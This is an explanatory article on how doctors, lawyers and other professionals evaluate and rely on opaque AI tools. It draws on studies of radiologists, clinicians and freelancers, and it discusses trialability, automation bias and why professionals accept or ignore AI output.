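# Black-box AI systems and the difficulty professionals have in evaluating them

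## What is a black-box AI system, and what does evaluating one involve?

A black-box AI system is one whose users can see its inputs and outputs, but not how it gets from one to the other. Doctors, lawyers, journalists and officials now work with many such systems. In 2019, for example, radiologists at a large American teaching hospital used one to look for signs of lung cancer. A radiologist first read the CT scan, a stack of X-ray cross-sections of the chest, without the tool's help, looking for nodules, small white spots that most people have and that are sometimes cancer. Then she clicked an icon, and the display jumped to a suspected nodule, which the tool had circled without giving a reason. Quite often the tool circled something she had not flagged and left a spot that worried her unmarked. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina,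 2022) quotes one radiologist, Dr. V, who wanted to know how the tool could "know that this is a nodule, but this isn't".

Most people drive cars and use computers without being able to explain how they work, and this rarely bothers them. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that not understanding a system becomes a problem when an expert has to combine its output with her own view into a single decision and take responsibility for it.

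### Why the workings stay hidden

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out why a system gave a particular result. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* attributes it to secrecy, the user's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the system.

Secrecy can make a system a black box. Some American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and a company that sells such a score may keep the formula as a trade secret. Even if a judge ordered the company to hand over the formula as computer code, a defence lawyer who had never learned to program would not understand it, though a programmer might. The lung tool was hard to understand because of its complexity. It ran on artificial neural networks, which pass the brightness of each point in an image through many layers of weighted sums. An engineer could print out every weight and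 still be unable to tell Dr. V why the tool circled one spot and not another.

Disclosure helps against secrecy, and a course or a hired expert helps where knowledge is missing, but neither does much about complexity. Developers have tried to address this with explanations, which accompany an output and give information about what led the system to it, such as a highlighted region of an image or a few written reasons. A chatbot will supply written reasons to anyone who asks. But those reasons are also output, and the user cannot see whether they had anything to do with the answer, so a chatbot that gives reasons can be just as much a black box as a system that only circles an area on a scan.

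### Judging the tool and judging the result

Dr. V's question could mean "is this tool any good?" or "is this circle right?" People often confuse these two questions, which need different evidence. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) was an early paper to distinguish trusting a model from trusting a single prediction enough to act on it.

To judge the tool, someone has to run it on many cases and count its errors. Two figures, sensitivity and specificity, usually summarise the results. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the tool catches, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unmarked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show cancer. If the tool marks 90 of those 100 and leaves 810 of the other 900 unmarked, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

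Both figures depend on a ground truth, the set of answers that the testers treat as correct. A high score means that the tool finds cancer if the testers followed patients for years and recorded who developed it. If the testers instead asked three radiologists to vote on each scan, a high score means only that the tool agrees with those radiologists, including when they were wrong.

A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity may well be good, but many of its marks can still be wrong. In the example, where 100 people in 1,000 have cancer, it marks 180 scans, and half of those marks are false alarms. In a screening programme where only 20 people in 1,000 have cancer, the same tool marks 18 scans correctly and 98 wrongly, so fewer than one mark in six is right. Even with an excellent test report, a radiologist can work out only the odds that a particular mark is right, and to do that she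 needs to know how common cancer is among her own patients.

To judge the circle, she needs evidence about this patient. She can scroll through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next, whereas a nodule stops abruptly. She can also check an older scan, since a spot that has not grown in five years is probably harmless. Dr. F, one of the radiologists Lebovitz and colleagues observed, looked into two unexpected circles in this way and recognised normal bits of bone. He had resolved those two cases but learned very little about the tool, because even a very good tool circles some bone.

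Other professions face the same two questions, but the evidence to answer them is not always available. A lawyer can check within minutes whether each precedent listed by a chatbot exists. A risk score can't be checked when it arrives, because nobody knows yet whether the defendant will reoffend. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people who work in medicine, law, journalism and public services, or study people who do. One legal expert pointed out that a defence lawyer could cross-examine a human expert about such a forecast, and asked of the score, "what am I supposed to do with that?"

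### Adoption and reliance

Adoption is the decision to use a system regularly. Yu and colleagues distinguish an organisation's decision from an individual's. The distinction matters because a hospital can buy a tool that its doctors never open. Reliance comes after adoption, and is how far a user lets the system's output determine their decisions. A radiologist who glances at every area the tool circles but never changes her report in response has adopted the tool but does not rely on it.

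Reliance is appropriate when the user follows the system where it is right and overrules it where it is wrong. Suppose a radiologist finds nothing on a scan, and the tool then circles a spot. She over-relies if she reports a nodule when the spot is bone, and under-relies if she dismisses a real nodule. Agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance because someone who agrees with a system may have already held the same view, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore like to record what people thought before they saw the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does in its scheme of outcomes.

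An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that people can rely on AI advice often without judging well when to rely on it. The advice was correct in 75% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of all trials, but most of these overrides were mistakes: they rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%. They therefore followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice in about 64% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have reached by always following the advice. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often participants followed it, but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

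However, judging people's reliance on AI by its outcome sometimes seems harsh. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the system in the rare case where it errs, the usual definition counts her choice as inappropriate. They prefer to call reliance appropriate when the user follows a system she can expect to perform better than she would. Researchers can score outcomes afterwards, and most of the experiments do, but a professional has to decide based on how well she expects the system to perform.

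Automation bias is a narrower fault than over-reliance. It means accepting an output without the scrutiny that would have shown it to be wrong. A radiologist shows automation bias if she reports a circled spot as a nodule without scrolling through the scan, when two minutes of scrolling would have revealed that it was bone. If no evidence available that day could have revealed the error, her mistake was not due to carelessness.

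### Easy to open, hard to judge

The sociologist Everett Rogers spent much of his career on how new tools and practices spread. His *Diffusion of Innovations*, which first appeared in 1962, names five attributes that affect how quickly people adopt something new:

- relative advantage: how much better it seems than what it replaces
- compatibility: how well it fits people's values, experience and needs
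- complexity: how hard it seems to understand and use
- trialability: how far someone can try it on a small scale before committing to it
- observability: how far its users and others can see the results

Rogers expected complexity to slow adoption and the other four to speed it up, though he conceded the evidence on trialability was not strong. His standard example of a trial is hybrid seed corn. In a 1943 study of Iowa farmers, every farmer who adopted the new seed had first tried it on a limited scale. A farmer could plant some of it, wait for the harvest and compare.

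Many AI systems are easy to try, but the quality of their work is hard to judge. A lawyer can open a chatbot in a browser and have a legal memo a minute later. She can see at once that the memo reads well, but she will discover whether it leaves out the one decision that sinks her case only by doing the research herself, or when her opponent brings it up in court. Economists use the term "credence goods" for things whose quality buyers can't properly judge even after using them, such as car repairs. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) applies the idea to AI services, because users can usually see the price, speed and interface but often can't see the reliability or the eventual cost of errors. Rogers similarly thought that software in general was less observable than hardware and usually spread more slowly for that reason.

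Observability can remain poor even after long use. In interviews for *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, Nicholson, Sloss and colleagues (2026) asked 15 American cancer nurses about Rogers's attributes as they applied to a hypothetical AI model that would predict when a patient's symptoms were about to get worse. All 15 agreed that earlier warning would help them. One was not sure that she would fully trust such a model "until it proves itself", a sensible condition that is surprisingly hard to meet. If the model predicts a fever, the nurse arranges treatment, and no fever comes, the treatment may have prevented it or the warning may have been false. She can't tell which from that patient, and she may not be able to tell from fifty like him unless someone also tracks similar patients whose nurses got no warning.

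### What time, training and a trial period contribute

If appropriate reliance depends on what a professional can expect of a system, she needs a basis for that expectation. Fok and Weld list several possible bases, which match fairly well the three things professionals often lack: a trial period, training and time.

A trial period produces a track record, preferably on the professional's own cases. An organisation may run a pilot, a limited test before full use. The pilot may be a silent trial, in which the system runs on live cases while the organisation hides the output from staff and later compares it with what happened. Any trial is a poor test of accuracy without outcome feedback, which means learning afterwards what the right answer was. Without it, a radiologist who tries a tool for a month learns how often it agrees with her, but not which of them to doubt when they disagree. Fok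 and Weld point out that a track record also has a limit. If the radiologist knows only that the tool is right more often than she is, her best policy is to follow it every time, and then the two together can never do better than the tool alone.

To do better, the radiologist has to know when the tool is likely to fail, and training can teach her this. Fok and Weld compare such a tool to a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but goes wrong in snow. An experienced photographer sees snow and takes over. Onboarding, which is what users learn about a system and the practice they get before using it in their work, could prepare a radiologist to do the same. If she learns that a tool often mistakes the ends of ribs for nodules, she will look twice at a circle near a rib. If she learns that it rarely raises a false alarm but misses many nodules, she can accept its circles fairly readily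 and concentrate on the scans without any. But someone must first find these weaknesses by testing, and they may differ at her hospital, which has its own scanners and patients.

With enough time, a professional can check the result itself. Dr. F, who thought the lung tool was worth the extra minutes, spent them examining the slices around each circle. A track record could not have replaced this check, because even a tool that is right 95% of the time doesn't show which circles are wrong. Extra time helps only when there is something to check the result against. A defence lawyer could spend a week on her client's risk score, but she would have nothing to check it against for years. She depends almost entirely on whether somebody has tested the score on earlier defendants and whether she can get the results.

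## Does the lack of a trial period keep professionals from adopting AI?

There is little evidence that the lack of a trial period keeps professionals from adopting AI. Rogers argued that people adopt a new tool sooner when they can try it first, and many doctors may well ignore an AI system that their hospital bought without letting them test it. But they could have other reasons for ignoring it. Professionals who explain why they don't use AI talk more about access, training and extra work than about trials. Researchers have also mostly recorded such opinions, and have seldom compared professionals who got a trial with those who did not.

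Trialability has a middling record as a predictor of adoption in research on innovation generally. Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein's 1982 meta-analysis of 75 articles on the attributes of innovations found that compatibility, relative advantage and complexity, but not trialability, had the most consistent relationship with adoption.

Medical AI shows a similar pattern. Bogner, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, screened 10,875 articles for accounts of clinical AI in real use. Only nine studies identified anything that had helped or hindered it. The reviewers sorted these factors using the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, a standard checklist of what affects whether a new practice becomes established. The strength of the evidence for a system came up in four of the nine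 studies, its complexity and its fit with existing work in three each, and its advantage over current practice in two. None of the reported factors fell under the checklist's entry for trialability.

This finding is weaker than it looks because all nine studies described systems already in use. A clinic that turned a tool down because nobody could try it would not have been included. The search also ended in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

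### What professionals say holds them back

Yu and colleagues sorted their 16 interviewees' answers into four factors: the professional's background, her view of the AI model, the consequences for her, and the consequences for others, such as her employer and clients. Seven of the 16 brought up opacity, and several complained that mistakes are harder to find when a system gives no reasons. One of the seven, the legal expert who objected that nobody can cross-examine a risk score, thought courts were in effect admitting expert testimony without the usual protections.

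A trial period would have done little to address that complaint. A defence lawyer does not decide whether the court uses the score, and if she tried it on a few clients, she would have to wait years to learn anything about its accuracy. A trial also wouldn't settle who is liable for mistakes. One interviewee from medicine said that a clinician who carries expensive malpractice insurance doesn't want to take instructions from an algorithm unless using it also removes her liability.

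Professionals do mention trials when interviewers ask about the whole course of adoption. *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 eye-care professionals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, only four of whom used AI in their clinical work. Almost all wanted onboarding suited to their role. Half would adopt a tool only if it met an actual need. Almost a third wanted to explore, compare and test tools before deciding, and almost a third expected their trust in a tool to grow gradually as they used it. The interviewees mentioned explainability less often.

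At the larger clinics, however, department heads, IT staff and senior doctors usually made the final decision, so the people who tried a tool were not always the ones who would work with it. Some workers have no say at all. The bank employees interviewed in *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) had to report an automated system's loan decisions to customers and explain them. A trial could have prepared them for those conversations, but it could not have affected whether they adopted the system, because that decision was not theirs.

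*Barriers, Facilitators, and Intention to Use AI for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Kritz, Holawatsch et al., 2026) surveyed 46 Austrian physicians in spring 2023, 24 of whom already used AI. Among the 44 who answered the questions about barriers, 17 of the 21 non-users said that AI was not available at their workplace, compared with 5 of the 23 users. This difference is expected, since doctors can hardly use software their department doesn't have, but it suggests that most of the non-users had not looked at a tool and turned it down. Lack of knowledge was a barrier for 7 of the non-users and 4 of the users.

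Nine users selected difficult integration with existing systems as a problem, compared with five non-users, and eight users selected poor usability, compared with four non-users. People often discover such problems only by working with a tool, so a trial would probably have revealed some of them before anyone paid for the tool.

The table shows how often the main obstacles and wishes came up in the studies that give some indication of frequency.

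| Study | Opacity | Training or knowledge | Time and workflow | Chance to try the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, 16 interviewees | 7 | 3 | 3 | no count |
| Schaffernak and colleagues, 22 interviewees | less often than usability or performance | almost all | no count | almost a third |
| Kritz and colleagues, 44 physicians | not on the questionnaire | 11 | 5 (one item with limited trust) | not on the questionnaire; 22 had no access at work |
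| Bogner and colleagues, 9 studies | 3 (under complexity) | 1 | 3 | 0 |

These numbers can't be ranked against each other, because the researchers asked different questions. The Austrian physicians chose from a fixed list that included neither opacity nor the lack of a trial. Interviewees tend to mention whatever is on their minds, and someone who has never had a trial period for any software may not think to ask for one.

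Workload is more prominent in larger reviews. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) summarised five earlier reviews of what doctors and others thought of clinical decision support systems. The key barriers were often disruption to clinical work and increased workload, and the key attraction was often usefulness. *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies and found that family doctors worried about poor fit with their records software and lack of training, as well as about trust and legal responsibility.

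Doctors were ignoring decision-support software long before it became a black box, which suggests that opacity is not the main thing keeping them away from AI. Two of the five reviews that Peek and colleagues summarised dealt only or mostly with rule-based systems, which use rules that experts write and doctors can in principle read. These systems still ran into much the same trouble as AI. Across 48 studies in primary care, increased workload was the greatest barrier to using them. Opacity probably adds to the difficulty, because Peek and colleagues did find that AI differs from rule-based systems in trust and transparency.

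### Free to use, expensive to try

Professionals can have free access to a tool and still never get a proper trial of it. *It is there, and you need it* (Simkute, Luger and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case, based on interviews with five developers and five scientists at a large research centre where the developers made AI software for scientists in the same building. The scientists interviewed were all PhD students, and the centre was collecting more data than anyone could process by hand. They needed the software and nobody had to approve a purchase, yet adoption remained low.

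When the interviewer asked the scientists to show how they would use the software, everyone she observed struggled with the command line, where users type commands instead of clicking. One scientist called the installation "absolute hell". Another had not been able to get anything out of a large set of biological data. The instructions were often missing, out of date or fit only for programmers, and one scientist could not find the necessary information in a printed guide.

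The developers thought they had done their part. They assumed that scientists knew some programming, and they ran one-off workshops, mostly about how the software worked underneath. They then expected the scientists to find uses for it by experimenting. One developer said that they trained people and "then let them get on with it". Anyone who got stuck could send an email, but one scientist admitted that pride kept people from asking about something so basic. The same scientist thought that a day or two with someone who knew the software would have made the rest of the project simpler.

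An Iowa farmer could try hybrid corn with the field and plough he already had. These scientists had to spend days or weeks on a trial before they knew whether the software suited their data, and one did not want to put in that much time only to find that it wasn't good enough.

Scientists became interested when someone else did most of the work. Developers once showed scientists what the software could do with data they were already working with, and the scientists wanted to know why nobody had told them before. Another scientist decided whether a program was worth the effort by watching a fellow scientist demonstrate it on Twitter. In Rogers's terms, such a demonstration offers observability in place of trialability, and it takes a few minutes to watch.

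Two of the five scientists worked with the developers as part of their projects, and these two were more positive about the software than the other three. Help from the developers probably contributed to this, but the two scientists' projects may also have suited the software better from the start. Ten interviews at one centre can't separate the two explanations.

### Do people adopt AI because they have tried it?

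Professionals often say that a trial would make them more willing to adopt AI. The cancer nurses in the study by Nicholson and colleagues said they would be more likely to use a model they could help to test. But the model was hypothetical, so none of them had tried it or turned it down. The researchers also matched the answers to the same attributes they had asked about, including trialability, so its appearance in the results is unsurprising.

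*Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health* (Hudson, Phan and Randall, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found something similar. Clinicians said they were more willing to engage with AI when they understood its limits, had a chance to practise with it and could see how it fitted their job. It is hard to tell how much the practice contributed, since it came together with the other two, and the evidence is again self-reported.

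*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) looked at doctors' past experience with AI. In the study, 420 American family doctors and internists imagined using a fictional tool, MedAssist, which advised them on whether to prescribe an antidepressant or refer a patient for an ADHD assessment. Doctors with earlier exposure to AI agreed more strongly that MedAssist had increased their confidence in the decision and improved the care they gave. The differences were about a quarter and a third of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not trust the tool more than the other doctors did, and they were no more willing to choose it for their own practice.

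That last result counts against the idea that exposure leads to adoption, because willingness to use the tool was the survey's closest measure of adoption. The positive results are also hard to interpret. Doctors counted as exposed if they had ever used AI in their research or practice, or merely said they could partly explain how it works. The researchers didn't assign doctors to be exposed, and doctors who are keen on AI probably try more AI tools and would probably also think more highly of an imaginary one. The researchers did randomly vary how much information doctors got about MedAssist, but the extra information made no significant difference to any of the answers.

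The Austrian survey leaves similar doubts. Physicians who already used AI thought they were more likely to use it in future, as would be expected since they had it at work. But after Kritz and colleagues adjusted for age, skills, perceived benefits and other differences, users' attitudes to AI were no better than non-users', and their intention to use it was not clearly stronger. Physicians whose colleagues considered AI important did have better attitudes and stronger intentions. The analysis included only 41 physicians, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of experience.

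People's opinions of AI may improve as they use it for reasons other than the experience itself. Yu and colleagues report that interviewees in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector all described viewing AI more favorably with more exposure, especially where their employers had adopted it. One clinician attributed the change to newer technologies and interfaces, and added that a hospital had recently given all its clinicians a secure language model to try. Better tools, more access and an employer's approval all arrived at about the same time.

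A trial can also put people off using a tool. One ophthalmologist in the study by Schaffernak and colleagues had adopted an AI tool, found that uploading the data was an extra chore, and switched to a tool that did it automatically. Simkute and colleagues mention earlier research on intelligence workers who used AI less, or gave it up, after seeing it perform badly. If a tool is bad, a trial that leads doctors to reject it has succeeded, though a hospital that wants its staff to use more AI may regard it as a failure.

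To find out whether trials increase adoption, a researcher could give a random half of a group of clinics a month's trial, then offer the tool to all of them and count how many in each half are using it a year later. None of these studies did this. Ideally the researcher would repeat the experiment with a second tool that makes many more mistakes. If a trial increased the use of both tools equally, it would be making doctors familiar with AI without helping them judge it.

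### Chatbots are easy to try and hard to judge

General-purpose chatbots are the best example in Rogers's favour. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone with a browser could try it for free. A year later the company reported 100 million weekly users. Professionals were among those who tried it, and Hudson and colleagues found that mental health clinicians knew such tools better than other kinds of AI. Three of the people Yu and colleagues interviewed liked chatbots because they allow back-and-forth discussion. One clinician explained that doctors are used to asking colleagues for a second opinion and then questioning them about it, whereas many decision tools give only a single recommendation.

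But chatbots are also cheap, useful for many kinds of work and available without an employer's permission. Any of these could have made them spread quickly, so comparing a chatbot with a hospital's scan reader provides only weak evidence about the effect of trialability.

Comparing different uses of the same chatbot is more informative. A psychologist can try ChatGPT on a diagnosis as easily as on a letter. If ease of trial determined adoption, she would be about as likely to use it for both. In the studies that Hudson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians mostly used such tools for administration, summaries, brainstorming and looking up general information, and much less for diagnosis, treatment planning or assessing risk. Lawyers can also try a chatbot easily, yet one legal expert told Yu and colleagues that it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work.

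Something other than trialability must account for these differences. The stakes are higher in a diagnosis than in a letter, and so are the risks to privacy. It probably also matters that the psychologist can judge a letter by reading it, while a diagnosis can read just as well and be wrong. An interviewee from public health made a similar point about spreadsheets. If an AI tool supplies a bad formula, the user types it in and finds that it doesn't work. (This isn't quite foolproof, since a formula that adds up the wrong column will run perfectly well.)

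People sometimes adopt tools whose errors they can't see. Lawyers increasingly use AI to search the documents in a case, though a lawyer who reads only what the tool selected won't know what it missed. One interviewee said that a lawyer would sometimes have noticed a document that the algorithm overlooked. Lawyers use these tools anyway because they save a lot of reading, and clients who pay by the hour may get a smaller bill.

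A tool's advantages are often apparent long before its errors. Chan and colleagues looked closely at 11 studies of generative AI in primary care, many of them about AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The scribes saved doctors a lot of typing but left them with drafts to check, and generative AI sometimes invented details that read coherently. A doctor who tries a scribe will notice on the first day that she is typing less, but she will notice an invented symptom only if she reads the draft carefully and remembers what the patient said. After a good first week, she may well keep the scribe with little idea of how often it invents details.

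Being easy to try probably does help a tool spread, mainly because people can quickly see what it saves them. But users can judge a tool from a trial only as well as they can recognise its mistakes. Sometimes a mistake is obvious on the first try. An interviewee from public health told Yu and colleagues about asking an AI model for analogies to explain vaccines to different communities. The model suggested a soccer game for Hispanic communities and a bulletproof vest for Black communities, and the interviewee saw at once what was wrong. When the interviewee repeated the test more recently, the model no longer made the mistake, so even this clear result applied only to the earlier version.

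## What do professionals do with AI results they cannot question?

At the hospital where Dr. V worked, radiologists in two departments mostly ignored their AI tools. Those in a third department checked the results against the scans and often changed their minds. All three tools were black boxes, so opacity alone can't explain the difference.

Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months there from January 2019. They watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. The radiologists specialised in chest, breast or children's imaging, and each department had one AI tool for one task. All three tools used neural networks, had done well in published tests and produced results without explanations. In every department, radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the output.

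### Three departments

The chest radiologists looked for lung nodules and often worried about missing one. A CT scan can show hundreds of small white circles that are only normal tissue or bone, while a rib can obscure a real nodule. A radiologist went through the scan several times, first in slices five millimetres thick and then in one-millimetre slices. Then she opened the tool's results, which differed from her own in most cases, usually because they included extra circles.

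The chest radiologists went back to the scan to examine these circles and regularly changed their reports after doing so. Dr. T, for instance, found three circles he had not expected. He rejected one and added the other two to his findings. When the results failed to load one afternoon, Dr. V messaged a technician, then phoned, and turned to another case while she waited. She scrolled through the scan several more times before writing the report without the tool.

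The breast radiologists each assessed over 100 patients a day, mostly from mammograms (breast X-rays), and spent less than three minutes on a case on average. It was hard to find suspicious areas and even harder to decide whether they were cancer. Radiologists compared the left and right breasts, looked at earlier mammograms and considered the patient's history, but often still disagreed with each other. The tool put a small symbol on each area it classified as malignant. Its results differed from the radiologist's opinion in the large majority of cases, again mostly because it marked more areas than she had.

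The breast radiologists usually glanced at the tool's extra marks and moved on. Dr. G dismissed many of them because the tool had marked ordinary scars and harmless specks of calcium. Dr. C could see no difference between the specks it marked and the ones it didn't. The radiologists also ignored the tool when it failed to mark something that worried them because, as Dr. I explained, nobody could call off a biopsy on that basis. Hospitals still had a reason to buy such tools, because in 2003 the US government required insurers to pay for the use of AI in breast screening. Breast imaging centres bought it widely.

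The children's radiologists used AI to estimate bone age, which shows whether a child's skeleton is developing on schedule and helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone. They expected AI to be good at this. A radiologist compared a single hand X-ray with a textbook's standard images, one for each year of age, and picked the closest match. The tool gave an age in years and months. It roughly agreed with the radiologist in about a third of cases.

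Dr. D once judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put him close to 10. She rechecked the same X-ray and textbook, found nothing new and kept her own estimate. Such disagreements made some radiologists doubt themselves as well as the tool, but rarely changed their conclusions. The radiologists didn't know which bones had affected the tool's result, and they couldn't have justified an age to the nearest month themselves.

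In published tests, the bone-age tool had agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases. They could still have disagreed often about the exact age, because two estimates a year apart can both fall within the normal range. Some of the disagreements that troubled the radiologists may therefore not have affected the child's treatment.

### How to check a result without an explanation

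Lebovitz and colleagues say the chest radiologists used "AI interrogation practices", meaning the ways an expert relates a tool's result to her own knowledge. The name is slightly misleading, because the radiologists examined the scan rather than questioning the tool.

The radiologist already has her own opinion, so she first finds where the AI's results differ from it. She enlarges that area, changes the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density, and looks at the neighbouring slices and any older scan. Then she accepts the AI's result, rejects it, or combines it with her first opinion into a new one.

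She can do all this without an explanation because the circle directs her to a place she can examine. Whether the spot is a nodule depends on the patient's lung, and the scan shows the same lung whatever led the tool to draw the circle. At the end she still doesn't know why the tool circled the spot, but she has a much better idea of whether to report it. (She won't find a nodule that both she and the tool have missed.)

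A bone age is harder to check because it is one number for the whole hand. If the number is off by a year, it doesn't show which part of the X-ray to recheck. Software could have mapped the parts of the X-ray that most affected the result, but the hospital had not installed it.

Developers can make results easier to check by tying them to a specific place or moment in the data. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes clinicians who assess babies' risk of cerebral palsy from video. They were used to replaying ten-second snippets together until they agreed on what they saw. The developers of an AI system for this task reasoned that if it showed which snippets indicated a higher risk, clinicians could rewatch those and judge for themselves.

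### Why only the chest radiologists?

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that whether professionals check AI results in this way may depend on whether the tool reduces their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how much they can inspect with their other equipment. The three departments differed in several of these respects at once, so the study can't show which mattered most.

The available images explain the behaviour of the children's radiologists, who had only one X-ray to look at, fairly well, but they explain the breast radiologists' behaviour less well. The breast radiologists had several two- and three-dimensional views from each mammogram, and often had earlier mammograms too. They closely examined suspicious areas they had found themselves, and could have examined the tool's marks in the same way.

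Their workload is probably part of the reason they didn't. Three minutes per patient leaves little time for extra marks. But workload does not explain much about the bone age assessments. The children's radiologists were busy too, yet each did only seven or eight of these a day, and Dr. D did take the time to look again but had nothing new to look at.

*AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a doctor and an AI system can disagree for two reasons. The AI may have detected a sign that the doctor overlooked, or the two may have judged the same signs differently. In the model, a doctor who finds no disease always changes her mind if she learns that she overlooked a sign she considers decisive. If the disagreement is about judgement, she changes her mind only if her own judgement is weak enough.

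Li and colleagues argue that this explains the difference between lung and breast cancer. A lung nodule is fairly easy to interpret once someone has pointed it out, whereas two experts can disagree about the same patch of breast tissue. This fits what the radiologists said. Dr. F liked the lung tool because it made nodules stand out. Dr. Z, in breast imaging, dismissed a mark on a mass that had already been there a couple of years earlier. But Li and colleagues' model is not based on data, and its basic version assumes that neither the doctor nor the AI ever flags an abnormality that isn't there, which real tools often do.

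False alarms may be an important part of the explanation. Lung nodules are so common that a circle on a chest scan has a reasonable chance of marking a real one, even if it is harmless. Cancer is rare in routine mammograms, so most marks there will be false alarms, as in the earlier screening example. A chest radiologist who checks ten circles may well find something she missed, while a breast radiologist could check a hundred marks and find nothing. It would be natural for the chest radiologist to keep checking and the breast radiologist to stop. This is only a plausible guess, because Lebovitz and colleagues did not report how many of each tool's marks were right.

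### Fear of looking replaceable

Doctors may also overrule AI to protect their careers. In one version of the model by Li and colleagues, a manager tries to work out which doctors have good judgement. The best doctors are right to overrule the AI when the disagreement is about judgement. A weaker doctor would make better diagnoses by following the AI, but the manager would then realise that she is weaker, so she overrules it too.

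Opacity can help in this situation. Suppose a good doctor finds no disease and the AI system does. If the AI detected a sign she overlooked, the patient has an 80% chance of having the disease. If it only weighed the same signs differently, the chance is 20%. If she knows that they only weighed the same signs differently, she will keep her diagnosis. If she can't tell why they disagree, and thinks it 60% likely that she overlooked something, she will put the chance of disease at 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56% and change her diagnosis. Once good doctors follow the AI, weaker doctors can follow it without losing face.

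The best evidence that people avoid AI to protect their image comes from outside medicine. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback would help decide which 30% of them got a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

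Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Visibility did not make them better at choosing which recommendations to follow. All workers had been told that the evaluator would look for whoever was likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same help. Telling workers that the evaluator already knew about their good track records did not remove the effect.

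Their fear was reasonable. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended on how accurate their eventual partner was. Almog's *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an earlier online experiment in which concern about their image also made people rely less on AI and perform worse, although their pay depended only on accuracy.

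Doctors are in a very different position from freelancers who sort images, and the evidence from them is mixed. Göndöcs and Dörfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists and concluded that they were not worried about their jobs. The dermatologists wanted to keep the final decision because a wrong diagnosis of melanoma, a skin cancer, can kill. But none of them had used AI with patients. The interviewer was also the operational director of the clinic where 11 of them worked, so they might have hesitated to tell her if they felt replaceable.

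Some doctors worry about what will happen if they overrule AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies. Twelve participants ignored its recommendations, but participants feared that doing so in practice could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble. One trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency, despite having "no idea how accurate it is".

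Career worries alone can't easily explain the differences between the three radiology departments. Lebovitz and colleagues found that attitudes to AI were similarly positive in all three, and that senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. Still, admitting an oversight may be less embarrassing than admitting a bad judgement, which would have made it easier for chest radiologists to change their minds.

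Radiologists in all three departments also opened the AI results routinely, so no one looked unsure for doing it. Routine use may matter to patients and clients too. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), several participants thought an expert who chose to consult AI might be uncertain or inexperienced, while some saw automatic AI support as a safeguard. However, few people left comments.

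### Was it a mistake to ignore the tools?

Nobody knows whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore their tool, because Lebovitz and colleagues did not have full records of the patients' outcomes. One radiologist called a patient back because of a spot the tool had not marked. A week later, Dr. L judged the spot benign from new images. If she was right, following the tool would have spared the patient the extra imaging. But one such case is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, since most spots are harmless and a tool that marked nothing would usually be right.

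It is equally unclear whether the chest radiologists' reports became more accurate. They felt more certain after checking the circles, but they could still have been wrong. The evidence about overruling an algorithm is sometimes better in courts. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* cites research on a bail court in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

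*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI to make decisions. It found especially consistent evidence that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI affected whether they accepted its advice (10 of 11 studies) and that wrong advice lowered their performance (9 of 10).

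Together, these findings are worrying because a doctor can't use her general opinion of AI to identify which of today's results is wrong. If she relies on that opinion to decide what to accept, she will follow too much bad advice or reject too much good advice. Clinicians did have some ability to distinguish good advice from bad. Two studies found that they agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, and two found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice.

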